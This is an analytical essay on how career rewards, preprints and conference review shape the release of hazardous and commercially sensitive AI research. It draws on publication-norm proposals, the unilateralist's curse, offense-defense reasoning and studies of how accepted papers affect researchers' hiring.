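# How academic and industry career incentives shape the publication of sensitive AI research

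## How AI research is published and rewarded, and what makes some of it sensitive

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers announce their results mainly in papers, and universities, companies and funders consider where they have published when deciding on jobs, promotions and grants. They also give credit for priority, or being first with a result, which puts researchers in a hurry. Most AI papers raise no safety question. A minority contain something that a criminal or a hostile state could use, or that the researchers' employer would rather keep from competitors, so researchers who want to publish also have a reason to hold back. People disagree about the effect of career pressure in such cases. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute argued in 2020 that it favours caution, because researchers who need accepted papers would not release rejected work by other routes.

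That argument depends on the distinction between formal and informal channels. A formal channel is a peer-reviewed conference or journal where accepted papers count toward hiring, promotion and funding. An informal channel is any way of releasing work publicly without peer review, such as a preprint, a blog or forum post, a code repository, a company web page or a talk. The same paper often appears in both, and may well appear in an informal channel first.

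### One paper, from result to citation

Suppose a team has found a cheaper way to train a language model (a program that learns to generate text by processing large amounts of it) and wants to present the method at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) in December 2026. At first, the only people who know about the method are the team, their close colleagues and, if they work for a company, whoever must approve publication there.

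The team may then post a preprint, the full paper without peer review, on a public server such as arXiv, where anyone can read it from that day. NeurIPS (2026), in its main-track handbook, permits this even under the authors' names, although its reviewers are supposed to judge papers without knowing who wrote them. Part of the reason it gives is that a preprint supplies a "date-stamp", which in practice means a claim to priority. Reviewers are not allowed to search for the preprint, and authors who advertise it aggressively risk breaking the rules.

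NeurIPS set the full-paper deadline for its 2026 conference at 6 May. Authors upload an anonymous file with at most nine pages of main text and a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and social impact, and they can add code and data. The submission then goes to a few reviewers, an area chair who recommends a decision, and the senior chairs above them. All of them must keep it confidential, and they may not use its ideas until the work is public. If the authors posted a preprint before submitting, confidentiality protects little beyond any unreleased code.

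Review lasts until 24 September, about twenty weeks. The authors respond to the reviews, and the reviewers discuss the paper among themselves. A reviewer or area chair who suspects a breach of the NeurIPS code of ethics, which covers weapons, security holes and surveillance among other things, can flag the paper for ethics reviewers. Ethics reviewers only comment, while the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds but reserve this for extreme cases. The fact sheet for the 2025 conference lists 21,921 technical reviewers and 641 ethics reviewers, or roughly one ethics reviewer for every 34 submissions (NeurIPS, 2025). That may be enough, since ethics reviewers see only flagged papers. Timing is the bigger weakness, because a paper's preprint may have been public for months by the time an ethics reviewer opens it.

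If the conference accepts the paper, the authors' names, the final text and the reviews become public, though the reviewers stay anonymous. The authors supply open links to any code they submitted, so other teams can run the method. They also write a short plain-language summary that NeurIPS (2026) wants journalists and policymakers to be able to follow, and at least one author presents the work in person. If the conference rejects the paper, the submission stays private unless the authors choose within two weeks to make it public, labelled as rejected. The preprint stays public, and the team can submit to another conference.

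Other researchers then cite the paper when they build on it, and they need not wait for the conference to accept or reject it. NeurIPS treats preprints and published papers the same when it decides which earlier work a new submission must acknowledge. A preprint can therefore bring readers, citations and priority, but not a NeurIPS acceptance to list on a CV.

### Why conferences carry the weight

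The leading AI conferences review and publish complete papers, and many of these papers never go on to appear in a journal. The best known are NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In most sciences, a conference talk is a preliminary report and the journal article is the lasting record.

Acceptances at the leading AI conferences are scarce, which makes them useful to anyone sorting through candidates. Submissions to the main programme of NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and the conference accepted 5,290 of the 2025 papers, just under a quarter. CVPR, the main conference on computer vision, is similarly selective. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper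 Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports that it accepted 4,089 of 16,092 papers, and quotes one of its program chairs describing it as among the most selective and prestigious events in the field. He is praising a conference he helps organise, but the figures do support his description of it as selective.

Speed probably helps conferences too. They tell authors in advance when a decision will come, whereas journals review on a rolling schedule, and machine learning changes a lot in a year. Some journals in the field are highly regarded, but even they rely on conferences to reach a larger audience. NeurIPS (2026) will include 88 papers from three journals at its December meeting, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, to give the work more visibility.

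### What a release contains

*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) splits publication into three decisions: what to release, when, and to whom. Accounts of the debate often treat it as a single yes-or-no decision. In deciding what to release, a team can announce a finding without explaining the method, explain the method without sharing the code, or share the code but keep back the model weights. These are the numbers that a system has learned in training, and they let someone else run it without training it again. Researchers also choose how much to publicize their work, promoting some papers heavily and leaving others to be found.

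Scientific insights, code and model weights help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that an insight is most useful to capable groups that could not quite have reached it themselves. Code is more useful to less skilled users, because an expert can rebuild it from the paper. Weights are most useful to people who cannot afford to train the model.

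Two teams that built language models in 2019 released them in different ways. In February, OpenAI described GPT-2 but withheld the weights of the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. It then released them in stages. A University of Washington team built Grover to write fake news so that others could study the threat. The team published the paper and the code, but for some months gave the larger weights only to researchers who asked by email, before opening them to everyone. This was an early form of tiered access, in which authors publish the main finding and give sensitive details only to vetted applicants.

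Full openness was never universal in AI research. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few researchers or labs always publish a system that others can run, and that many papers lack the detail needed for straightforward replication. The usual reasons are practical or commercial.

### Hazardous and commercially sensitive research

Research can be sensitive in two ways. It is hazardous if publishing it could help someone cause serious harm. Grover, a working disinformation generator from a university team with no product to protect, is an example. Research is commercially sensitive if publishing it could help a competitor or embarrass the employer. The cheaper training method in the example above would be commercially sensitive if its authors worked at an AI company, because rivals could copy it within weeks. Publishing it need not harm the public.

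A company will protect commercially sensitive work without outside pressure because it loses money when its trade secrets get out. The harm from hazardous work, by contrast, falls mostly on strangers while the authors get credit for the paper, so someone else has to give them a reason to hold back.

Some work is sensitive for both commercial and security reasons. A paper that fully described how the company Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, would show competitors and people who want to break into computers how to build one of the most capable systems of its time. Anthropic published a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and risks, in which it explained that the jump in capabilities had led it not to make the model generally available. The public received the findings without the model, much as with GPT-2 seven years earlier.

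AI researchers and companies cite danger as a reason for withholding their work far more often than they did when the debate began. In 2018, AI researchers who held results back usually did so to protect intellectual property, for instance so that nobody would beat them to the next result. *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that leading companies were increasingly restricting access to their strongest models because of possible misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and mentions the models GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos. The two observations are not quite comparable, since the earlier one concerns research results and the later one concerns access to finished products.

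Outsiders also find it hard to tell which motive is behind a decision. Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts saw the cautious releases more as marketing than as safety decisions, though most agreed that AI's hacking abilities had become dangerous. Critics had made the same complaint about GPT-2. In 2019, Whittlestone and Ovadya worried that labs could use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves, and they wanted established procedures that would let others trust such decisions.

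### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Even a plainly hazardous paper may be worth publishing, because it can help defenders as well as attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe weigh the two effects by comparing the world with the publication to the world without it, and asking whether the paper adds more to attackers' ability to do harm or to defenders' ability to prevent it.

How much a paper helps attackers depends on whether they would have gained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. It also depends on whether they can use it, which requires finding and understanding the paper and may require money or further skills that no paper provides. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

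The same considerations apply to defenders, but defenders also need a solution. So the framework adds how many people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether a good one exists, and how much it costs to put it in place everywhere.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common defence that another group will soon publish the same thing. Every group could say this, and then all of them would publish. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Career competition makes the defence easy to believe, because a researcher racing to publish first already expects a rival to publish soon.

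This test favors disclosing flaws in ordinary software. Attackers have a fair chance of finding a given flaw themselves, so keeping it secret adds little safety. The maker can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Security researchers therefore tend to warn the maker first and tell the public soon afterwards.

In other fields, the difficulty is finding a remedy. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys, and he said there was no simple, fully effective countermeasure other than giving up master keys. For some viruses, every attempt to develop a vaccine has failed. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a nuclear bomb but doesn't help anyone build a shelter against one.

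Shevlane and Dafoe think that much AI misuse belongs with these harder cases because it exploits social habits. Their example is a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can remove. Automatic detection of fakes also has limits. When the Grover team filtered its model's articles through a detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect than the unfiltered set. A detector for fake voices might also have to monitor everyone's calls.

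Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would, on balance, weaken security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Several researchers who released language models at the time believed the opposite. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, argued that defenders needed access to such tools to study them, and two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. The students' success is decent evidence that some attackers could have done the same, but weaker evidence about the many who lack the skill or computing power. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that all possible wrongdoers should be considered, not only the most capable. However, they reason from examples and do not count actual misuse. They also leave out the ordinary benefits of open science, which they accept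 could outweigh a loss of security.

Claude Mythos Preview is an awkward case for this scheme, because its danger lies in software, where disclosure usually favours the defence. The model found thousands of flaws in operating systems and browsers, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. A patch fixes one flaw, but attackers who have the model can look for the next. Security researchers customarily warn a product's maker about a flaw before they tell the public, and Anthropic did something similar with a tool for finding flaws by giving access first to partners working on defence. The head start was short. Less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive questions in biology. It kept Mythos 5, with some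 of those safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

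## The argument that career needs keep risky research in formal channels

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) grew out of two workshops that the institute ran in May 2020 with the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups. The Partnership on AI later published a separate white paper with the same title and six recommendations of its own. The institute wanted conferences and journals to be stricter about hazardous research.

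Under one of its proposals, reviewers would score each risk on a list from 0 to 5 for how likely it is, then multiply that score by a weight for how bad the consequences could be. They would add up the results, and the conference would average the totals across reviewers. A paper above a set limit could then face rejection, further review by outside experts, or stricter conditions for publication.

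The institute calls measures like this "norms". In stricter usage, a publication norm is a shared expectation about what to publish, when and in how much detail, which people enforce mainly through reputation. A publication control is a rule backed by a sanction, such as rejection, dismissal or a legal penalty. The scoring scheme is a control because a bad score can get a paper rejected. But the conference can only decline to publish the paper, so the authors can still release it elsewhere.

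### The worry and the reply

The institute calls this possibility a "black market" for research. Stricter rules might drive refused work underground, where researchers would publicise it by other means. The work would also escape mainstream criticism that might have exposed its dangers, so the rules could make harmful AI more likely. The general term for this is displacement, which means releasing work that a formal channel refused or would refuse through an informal channel or a less demanding venue.

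The institute thinks displacement is unlikely. Its reply takes up only a few sentences, which come apart into five premises:

1. The people able to do innovative and risky AI work mostly belong to universities and companies.
2. Universities and companies both reward papers in reputable journals and conferences.
3. Releasing refused work in some other way is "of limited use" to a career.
4. Refused authors therefore have no incentive to release it by another route.
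5. They may turn instead to work that can pass the stricter rules.

The institute concludes that underground research is very unlikely to be dangerous enough to count against stricter rules. This could be true even if the rules pushed some research underground, as long as they prevented more harm than they displaced. The institute hedges several steps of its argument and gives no figures for any of them.

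In the third premise, the institute describes putting research out "without it being published or affiliated with their institution" as "of limited use", but this wording describes something close to an anonymous leak. An ordinary preprint carries the authors' names and usually their employer's, and it can be much more useful to them. The institute seems to have compared journal articles with leaks and left out preprints, the most common case in between.

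The institute also argues that refused work will receive "minimal attention" even if it gets out. On this view, a hazardous paper does more damage in a respected journal because other researchers look there for the latest results and the public trusts what reviewers have approved. The institute likens refusal to "strategic silence", the practice of denying misinformation a platform by not discussing it.

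The institute's own evidence is mixed. It says that dubious AI research from preprint servers and low-quality journals has often received popular media coverage, and it gives the example of a system that supposedly identified people's sexual orientation. Leading researchers debunked the work, but the press covered it heavily. The institute blames the false legitimacy that publication gave it, which supports the case for stricter journals, though the coverage of preprints does not. Press coverage is also a poor measure of how dangerous research is, since a few skilled attackers can use a paper that no journalist has noticed.

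Two other passages are in tension with the reply. To guard against discrimination, the institute proposes that publishers keep a public list of refused papers with the reasons for refusal. That list would help anyone looking for hazardous papers to find them. In a later passage on the abuse of release rules, the institute also warns that suppressing research could encourage "underground attempts at recreating the systems without proper controls", so it had not entirely dismissed the worry about a black market.

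### Release or silence

Suppose a conference rejects a paper because it is hazardous, and no other formal channel will take it. The author can then release it informally or keep quiet. As an illustration with made-up values, in arbitrary units of benefit to the author, informal release might bring credit worth 15, minus 2 for effort and 5 for concern about the harm it might do. The net benefit of release is 15 − 2 − 5 = 8, while that of silence is 0, so the author is better off releasing the paper.

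That sum leaves out the value of a formal paper because the refusal has already removed it, even if an acceptance would have been worth a hundred times as much as a preprint. The institute's third premise compares informal release with formal publication, but a refused author is choosing between informal release and no release.

Suppose release also carries a 20% chance that the author loses formal standing worth 100, perhaps because conferences bar them or an employer dismisses them. The expected loss is 20, so the net value of release is 8 − 20 = −12. With these values, silence is the better choice whenever the chance of punishment is above 8%.

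Career needs can therefore keep refused work out of sight, but only if somebody notices the release and punishes it. The institute mentions no such penalty. Without one, its argument holds only if informal credit is very small, which in this example means below 7, the point where effort and concern cancel it out. That is a stronger claim than "limited", and it looks doubtful because computing researchers interviewed for *Everyone Else Does It* (2025) said preprints had helped their careers.

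Authors can have reasons for release besides credit, so "no career benefit" does not imply "no incentive". Whittlestone and Ovadya point to a conflict inside the Montréal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI. One principle supports restricting access when misuse would endanger public health or safety, while another is that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all". If an author gets no credit but puts a value of 10 on openness, release is still worth 10 − 2 − 5 = 3 to them.

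The two Brown University students who rebuilt GPT-2 to prove a point about withholding it fit this description fairly well. The first premise covers them because they belonged to a university, yet they announced their version in a blog post. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that OpenAI's delay of several months compared badly with computer security, where researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. The students' case shows that affiliation alone doesn't produce restraint, but it isn't an example of displacement, because no conference had refused their work.

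As a third option, a refused author may be able to try another conference or journal. If an acceptance is worth 50 and the next venue offers a 40% chance of one, submitting there is worth 20, well above the 8 from informal release. In this situation, the author's need for formal papers helps spread the work. The institute complains about authors who make quick, minor changes to a rejected paper and send it to one conference after another until it is accepted, and about predatory journals that print almost anything for a fee. It suggests requiring authors to say where they submitted a paper before and why it was rejected. That could greatly reduce displacement to other formal venues, but it would not help with preprints.

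The fifth premise is the strongest, because it concerns a choice researchers make before there is a paper to refuse. A researcher picking next year's project still has the full value of an acceptance at stake. If hazard adds 40 percentage points to the chance of refusal, the hazardous project has an expected value 20 lower than a safe one. Informal release afterwards would recover only about 3 of that (40% of 8). Stricter rules could therefore steer researchers away from hazardous topics while doing little about hazardous results that already exist. They could also deter useful defensive work if reviewers can't tell it apart from hazardous work.

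### When the preprint comes first

In AI, the work is often already public when the refusal arrives, but this argument assumes it is still secret. Shevlane reports in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis drawing on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, that authors often post a preprint when they submit a paper, and that conferences, including NeurIPS, generally tolerate this. Researchers also expect one another to share the code.

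The author then no longer has to choose between the two channels. An author with a 25% chance of an acceptance worth 50 can expect 12.5 from submitting. Posting a preprint first adds the same 8 as before, for a total of 20.5, and the author keeps the 8 whether or not the conference accepts the paper. Posting stops being worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of acceptance by more than 16 percentage points, which could happen at a venue that forbids preprints or penalizes them.

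The institute's question about what people do after a refusal comes too late for these authors, because they have already posted a preprint and a refusal can only withhold the extra credit of acceptance. For its rules to affect what gets released, a conference has to influence authors before they post, either by announcing in advance that it will not accept certain work or by counting early release against the paper.

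### One release is enough

The institute's reply concerns what a typical researcher would do. When several groups have the same hazardous result, the researcher most willing to publish matters more, because the first full release ends the secrecy.

If N groups hold a result and each releases it with probability p, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten groups and a 20% chance each, that chance is 89%. The table shows the probability for other values of N and p.

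| Chance that each group releases | 3 groups | 10 groups | 50 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 89% | over 99% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% |

Career pressure might well cut each group's chance of releasing a result from 20% to 5%, so three out of four groups that would have released it would now stay silent. With ten groups, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one releases it. Lowering that chance to 10% would require 99 groups in every hundred to hold back. The institute's argument is much stronger for a result that only one or two groups can produce.

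The formula assumes that the groups decide independently, but real groups don't do so entirely. They may follow the same debates, work under similar employers' rules, or have trained in the same laboratories. If all ten always made the same decision, a 20% chance each would mean a 20% chance overall, so the overall chance for groups that tend to agree is between 20% and 89%. Each group's chance of publishing can also rise as more groups get close to the result, because a group that suspects a rival is about to publish may hurry to claim priority.

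The calculation also treats release as all or nothing. A first release may leave out the code or the weights, or it may come two years later than it would have without the rules. Such a delay can be valuable if defenders use the time.

### The unilateralist's curse

In the release-or-silence model, authors publish hazardous work because they gain from it or value openness for its own sake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why the same thing can happen when everyone involved cares only about the public good. In one of its imagined cases, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. None of them is seeking promotion, and most think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery in a conference talk, which is enough to make the details widely known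 soon afterward.

The mechanism is close to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has most overestimated the item's worth. Similarly, the group with the most optimistic estimate determines whether a result is released, even if the average estimate is accurate. Suppose releasing a result would do a net harm of 1. Each group estimates the value of release with a random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and releases the result if its estimate is positive. A group releases it mistakenly if its error exceeds +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one group does so is about half with four groups and 82% with ten.

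If a few groups are too cautious about a beneficial release, their errors do not cause the same trouble, because another group will probably go ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Groups can pool what they know, although sharing hazardous research may itself be dangerous. Each group can also raise its threshold for acting. In a version of their model where release is as likely to be good as bad, two groups should each act only if their estimate of its value is above 0.54, and four groups only if it is above 1. Or everyone can defer to an institution. For example, early this century, after two studies that some people thought could help bioweapons developers, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen submissions for material that is easy to misuse. Bostrom and colleagues think the journals' compliance may have helped lift the unilateralist's curse. It would have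 helped more if rejected authors also accepted the decision, but the agreement couldn't make them do so.

The curse applies only when several groups are able to act and release would be harmful on balance. Adding more groups makes little difference if they share the same evidence and make the same mistakes. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, adds in its footnotes that the risk disappears if errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it, because no group could then mistake the release for a good idea. General pessimism about publishing can offset the curse for a while, but as long as large errors remain possible, the risk grows again with the number of groups.

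Self-interest is the most important exception here. An author who knows that a release is harmful and goes ahead for the credit has not misjudged it. One release is still enough to cause the harm, but the remedies differ. Warning well-meaning researchers about the unilateralist's curse may make them more careful, whereas an author who wants the credit needs a different incentive, so a policy aimed at one group could easily miss the other.

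The curse also works in reverse. When any one person can block a paper, the most pessimistic person decides, and good work may never appear. A company that requires several managers to approve each paper has this problem, and so would a conference that let a single reviewer veto a paper for safety reasons. A single conference in a field with many others does not, because researchers can submit elsewhere, which also makes displacement possible.

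Bostrom and colleagues admit that a general habit of deferring to the group might not have improved the past, since much progress came from people whom their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, on the American war in Vietnam, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, cites this admission as a reason to doubt the whole case for conformity. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong deference to authority in earlier times may have limited the unilateralist's curse.

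Bostrom and colleagues add that this deference has weakened in science, partly because scientists now win honours and prizes for originality and for being first. They suspect that ambition has made researchers readier to act alone, whereas the institute expects it to keep them inside the formal channels. Both could be right if researchers get formal papers published by following a venue's rules but get credit for being first by working fast.

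Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that existing institutions often manage the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. He makes exceptions for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and gives future AI, but not the AI of 2016, as an example of all three. Applied to hazardous AI research today, his test is whether later checks can prevent the misuse of a released paper, as drug trials catch dangerous drugs before they reach patients. A preprint with working code often faces very few such checks.

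### What would confirm or refute the premises

Testing whether the relevant people mostly work at universities and companies would require a list of known hazardous results and where the authors worked when they released them. A long run of releases by independent or anonymous authors would count against the premise. Conference programmes alone can't settle the question because, as Shevlane notes, authors do not have to be based at a university. Even if the premise is true, it may not be enough to support the argument. If 95% of capable people have an employer who cares about papers, the other 5% could still include several groups, and a release by any one of them would make a hazardous result public.

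Hiring and promotion decisions would show whether employers reward formal papers. Universities could easily do so while companies reward products or unpublished work instead. Researchers could test the claim that other routes are of limited use by showing employers CVs that differ only in whether they include a preprint. The usual comparison, between a preprint and an accepted paper, would not measure how much a preprint helps compared with having no paper at all.

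Testing the premise that refused authors have no incentive to release their work would require a study of papers refused on safety grounds. Researchers would check whether each paper later appeared elsewhere and compare the rate with that for papers refused for ordinary reasons. They would need to record dates, because a preprint posted before the refusal doesn't count as displacement. If most of the refused hazardous papers stayed private, the institute's premise would have good support. Interviews could then establish whether the authors held back because of their careers, their employers' rules or their own doubts about the work.

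A rule change at one conference would test whether researchers turn to safer work. If hazardous topics became rarer both in submissions to that conference and in the same authors' preprints, the authors probably changed direction. If the topics vanished from the submissions but became more common in preprints, the rules mainly moved the work there. A similar conference that kept its old rules would help separate the effect of the change from ordinary shifts in which topics are popular.

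All these tests are limited because withheld papers usually leave no public trace. A search of public servers will find the hazardous papers that authors posted and miss the ones they never released, so it will tend to exaggerate displacement. Conferences could correct for this because they hold private lists of the submissions they refused. They would need to pool those lists, though, since refusals on ethical grounds are rare and one year at one venue may yield too few to support a conclusion.

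## What a conference or journal paper is worth to a researcher

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute assumed that universities and companies both reward papers in reputable venues, and that releasing work in other ways does little for a career. Hiring data on AI researchers support the first assumption fairly well, at least for companies. The second assumption is weaker, because scientists also earn credit for being first to report a result.

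### Why scientists get paid in recognition

In 1957 the sociologist Robert K. Merton argued that the only property scientists keep in a discovery is other people's recognition that they made it. *The reward system of science* explains that, in his account, science rewards people who live up to its norms, one of which is that findings belong to everyone.

Economists later worked out why this arrangement suits whoever pays the scientists. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, considered how rewarding priority fits with the norm of disclosure, and David (2003) explains the reasoning in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*. A university can check that a researcher comes to the laboratory and gives her lectures, but it can learn little about the quality of her research from her attendance, so it has to pay for results. A second paper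 reporting the same finding is worth much less than the first. The usual solution is therefore a fixed salary, which protects researchers whose projects fail, plus a reward for being first, in the form of reputation, promotion, research money and prizes. Researchers have to disclose a finding to collect that reward, and they may lose it if they wait.

In David's account, a researcher's reward depends on other scientists agreeing that the finding matters and that the researcher made it first. In AI, a dated preprint can often settle who was first. A conference acceptance mainly helps to establish that the finding matters, because it shows that reviewers thought well of the work. The theory therefore explains why researchers need to publish, but not why they need a conference or journal to do it. It also explains why hazardous research is awkward for science, since researchers get no credit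 for a discovery they sensibly keep secret.

### What an acceptance adds

In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, a discussion paper that has not been peer-reviewed, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) measured what a formal paper adds for a researcher. They followed about 150,000 people who published at computer science conferences between 2000 and 2023, matching each person's papers to the education and job history on their online professional profile.

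Much of the demand for these people now comes from companies. Three years after finishing a PhD in 2005, about 5% of researchers worked for one of six "top firms" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft), and 26% were on the tenure track, the university path that can lead to a permanent post. Among those who finished in 2020, 11% were at a top firm and 15% were on the tenure track. Each AI paper before the PhD was associated with a 0.7-percentage-point higher chance of starting at a top firm, a 9% increase relative to the average. PhD graduates with AI papers were less likely to start on the tenure track, while papers in other areas of computer science were associated with staying in academia.

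These correlations could arise simply because people who want industry jobs choose to work on AI. Ideally, a study would separate a paper's effect from its authors' ambitions by accepting papers at random. Miserocchi and colleagues found a rough substitute at ICLR, one of the three leading AI conferences, which makes all submissions, reviews and decisions public, even for rejected papers. Three or four reviewers usually rate each paper from 1 to 10, and an editor then decides. Editors accepted more than 80% of papers with an average rating above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. For papers in between, the decision could depend heavily on which editor handled them.

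The study covers about 18,000 authors who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. For the main comparison, Miserocchi and colleagues left out those already at a top firm the year before and measured how the careers of accepted and rejected authors changed after the decision. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have moved to top firms at the same pace if the decision had no effect.

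That assumption looked doubtful for the raw groups, because accepted authors typically had ratings above 6 and rejected authors around 4, and accepted authors were more likely to have previously worked at a top firm. So Miserocchi and colleagues gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled accepted ones. If p is the estimated probability that an author's paper would be accepted, a rejected author gets a weight of p/(1 − p). A rejected author with a 60% chance of acceptance counts as 1.5 people, and one with a 10% chance counts as about 0.11. They chose the probabilities so that, after weighting, the two groups had the same average age, education, job history and publication record, and the same typical and lowest ratings.

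After this adjustment, an acceptance raised the chance of working at a top firm by about 3 percentage points in the first year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. The unadjusted estimate was 2.4 points, which was already 54% above the rate at which rejected authors moved. The adjusted gains depended on where authors were in the year before the conference:

| Position before the conference | Average gain (percentage points) | Gain in the third year |
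|---|---|---|
| Student or postdoc | 5.7 | 9.4 |
| Company outside the top six | 4.2 | about 5 |
| Other academic post | about 2 | about 2 |

Some of the gain may come from meeting recruiters at the conference, since an accepted paper comes with an invitation to present there and a preprint doesn't. ICLR sponsors pay between $5,000 and $100,000, have a booth and often hold recruiting events. Students and postdocs whose papers were accepted were about 1 percentage point more likely to join one of the smaller sponsors within a year. They were no more likely to join companies that had sponsored the conference only in a neighbouring year, which suggests that being at the same conference mattered.

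Among students and postdocs, the results differed sharply by sex. Accepted men were 9.4 points more likely than similar rejected men to be at a top firm after three years, but no more likely to be on the tenure track. Accepted women were 7 points more likely to be on the tenure track one to two years later, while their early gain of 2.8 points at top firms did not last. The estimates for women are less precise because they rest on 728 women, compared with 2,354 men. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities' efforts to hire more women may explain the difference. The result for men only weakly supports the institute's claim about universities. A single ICLR paper may be too small a part of a tenure-track application for its effect to show up.

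### How much weight the ICLR estimate can bear

Miserocchi and colleagues could adjust only for what they could measure. An editor may see promise in a paper that isn't reflected in its ratings, and a recruiter may later see it too. Accepted papers still had average ratings 0.38 points higher after the adjustment, so the gain may partly reflect better work. A separate comparison of 1,263 matched pairs gave noisier results of similar size. Accepted authors were no more likely to report a full-time job, which makes it less likely that the gain appeared only because they updated their profiles more often. The definition of a top firm leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, where hiring may work differently.

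The study is unusually relevant to the institute's argument because ICLR made rejected papers public too, so an employer could have read either group's work. The estimate is therefore close to the value of acceptance on top of informal release, and it supports the claim that a formal paper is worth more than an informal one. It does not measure the value of informal release by itself, since no group kept its work private. It may also understate the value of formal papers, since rejected authors could submit the same work to another conference.

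It is less clear whether acceptance still counts for as much. In a 2014 NeurIPS experiment that Miserocchi and colleagues cite, 60% of accepted papers were rejected when a different editor handled them a second time. At a conference that accepts a quarter of submissions, a lottery would have rejected 75% of them, so acceptance carried some information, but not much. NeurIPS has since grown, and it accepted more than half as many papers in 2025 as it received in 2020. Acceptance is therefore a less exclusive credential than it was, even if the odds of getting a paper accepted are still poor.

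Employers may still value acceptance. The ICLR authors gained from it several years after the NeurIPS experiment, even though anyone could look up the ratings of the rejected papers. A recruiter with thousands of candidates and no time to read their work might even rely on acceptance more. The job histories end in 2023, though, so they don't cover employers' reactions to the record submission numbers since then.

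### A ticket to a job with less publishing

Formal papers often help researchers get jobs at top firms, where they then publish much less. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who joined top firms with researchers who moved to tenure-track posts, following both groups from five years before the move to five years after. Five years after the move, the top-firm group's yearly output had fallen by about 57% relative to the other group, and its output of AI papers by about 46%.

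Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that these moves reduce the number of public papers by about 1,050 a year in AI and 1,978 a year in other areas of computer science. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure. It is too high if researchers had been publishing unusually fast because they hoped to be hired, since their output would then have fallen somewhat anyway. If they would otherwise have kept increasing their output faster than their tenure-track peers, the figure is too low.

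The decline in publishing affected strong papers as well as weak ones. Researchers at top firms became more likely to publish AI papers in the most-cited tenth, but less likely to publish such highly cited papers in other areas. Security had one of the largest declines outside AI, which matters because security researchers often find the flaws that defenders need to fix. Miserocchi and colleagues suspect that companies are replacing public papers with internal research, and cite a finding by Akcigit and colleagues that researchers who move to industry patent almost six times as much.

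Researchers probably want a formal paper most just before they are hired, though the institute assumes that career pressure is roughly constant. Once they have the job, what gets published depends much more on the employer.

### The price of coming second

A researcher who delays a paper for safety reasons risks losing priority to someone who doesn't. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the effect of losing priority in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and similar molecules. Most journals require them to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, before publication. The archive usually keeps the structure hidden for two to six months, until the paper appears.

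This allowed Hill and Stein to find 1,611 races in which separate teams had uploaded the same or a very similar structure before any of them could see a rival's. They counted the team whose structure became public first as the winner. In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine uploaded its structure a week before a team at Leiden University, and Irvine's became public two months earlier. Irvine published in *Science* and Leiden in the less prestigious *Journal of Molecular Biology*. Over five years, Irvine's paper received 52 citations and Leiden's received 39.

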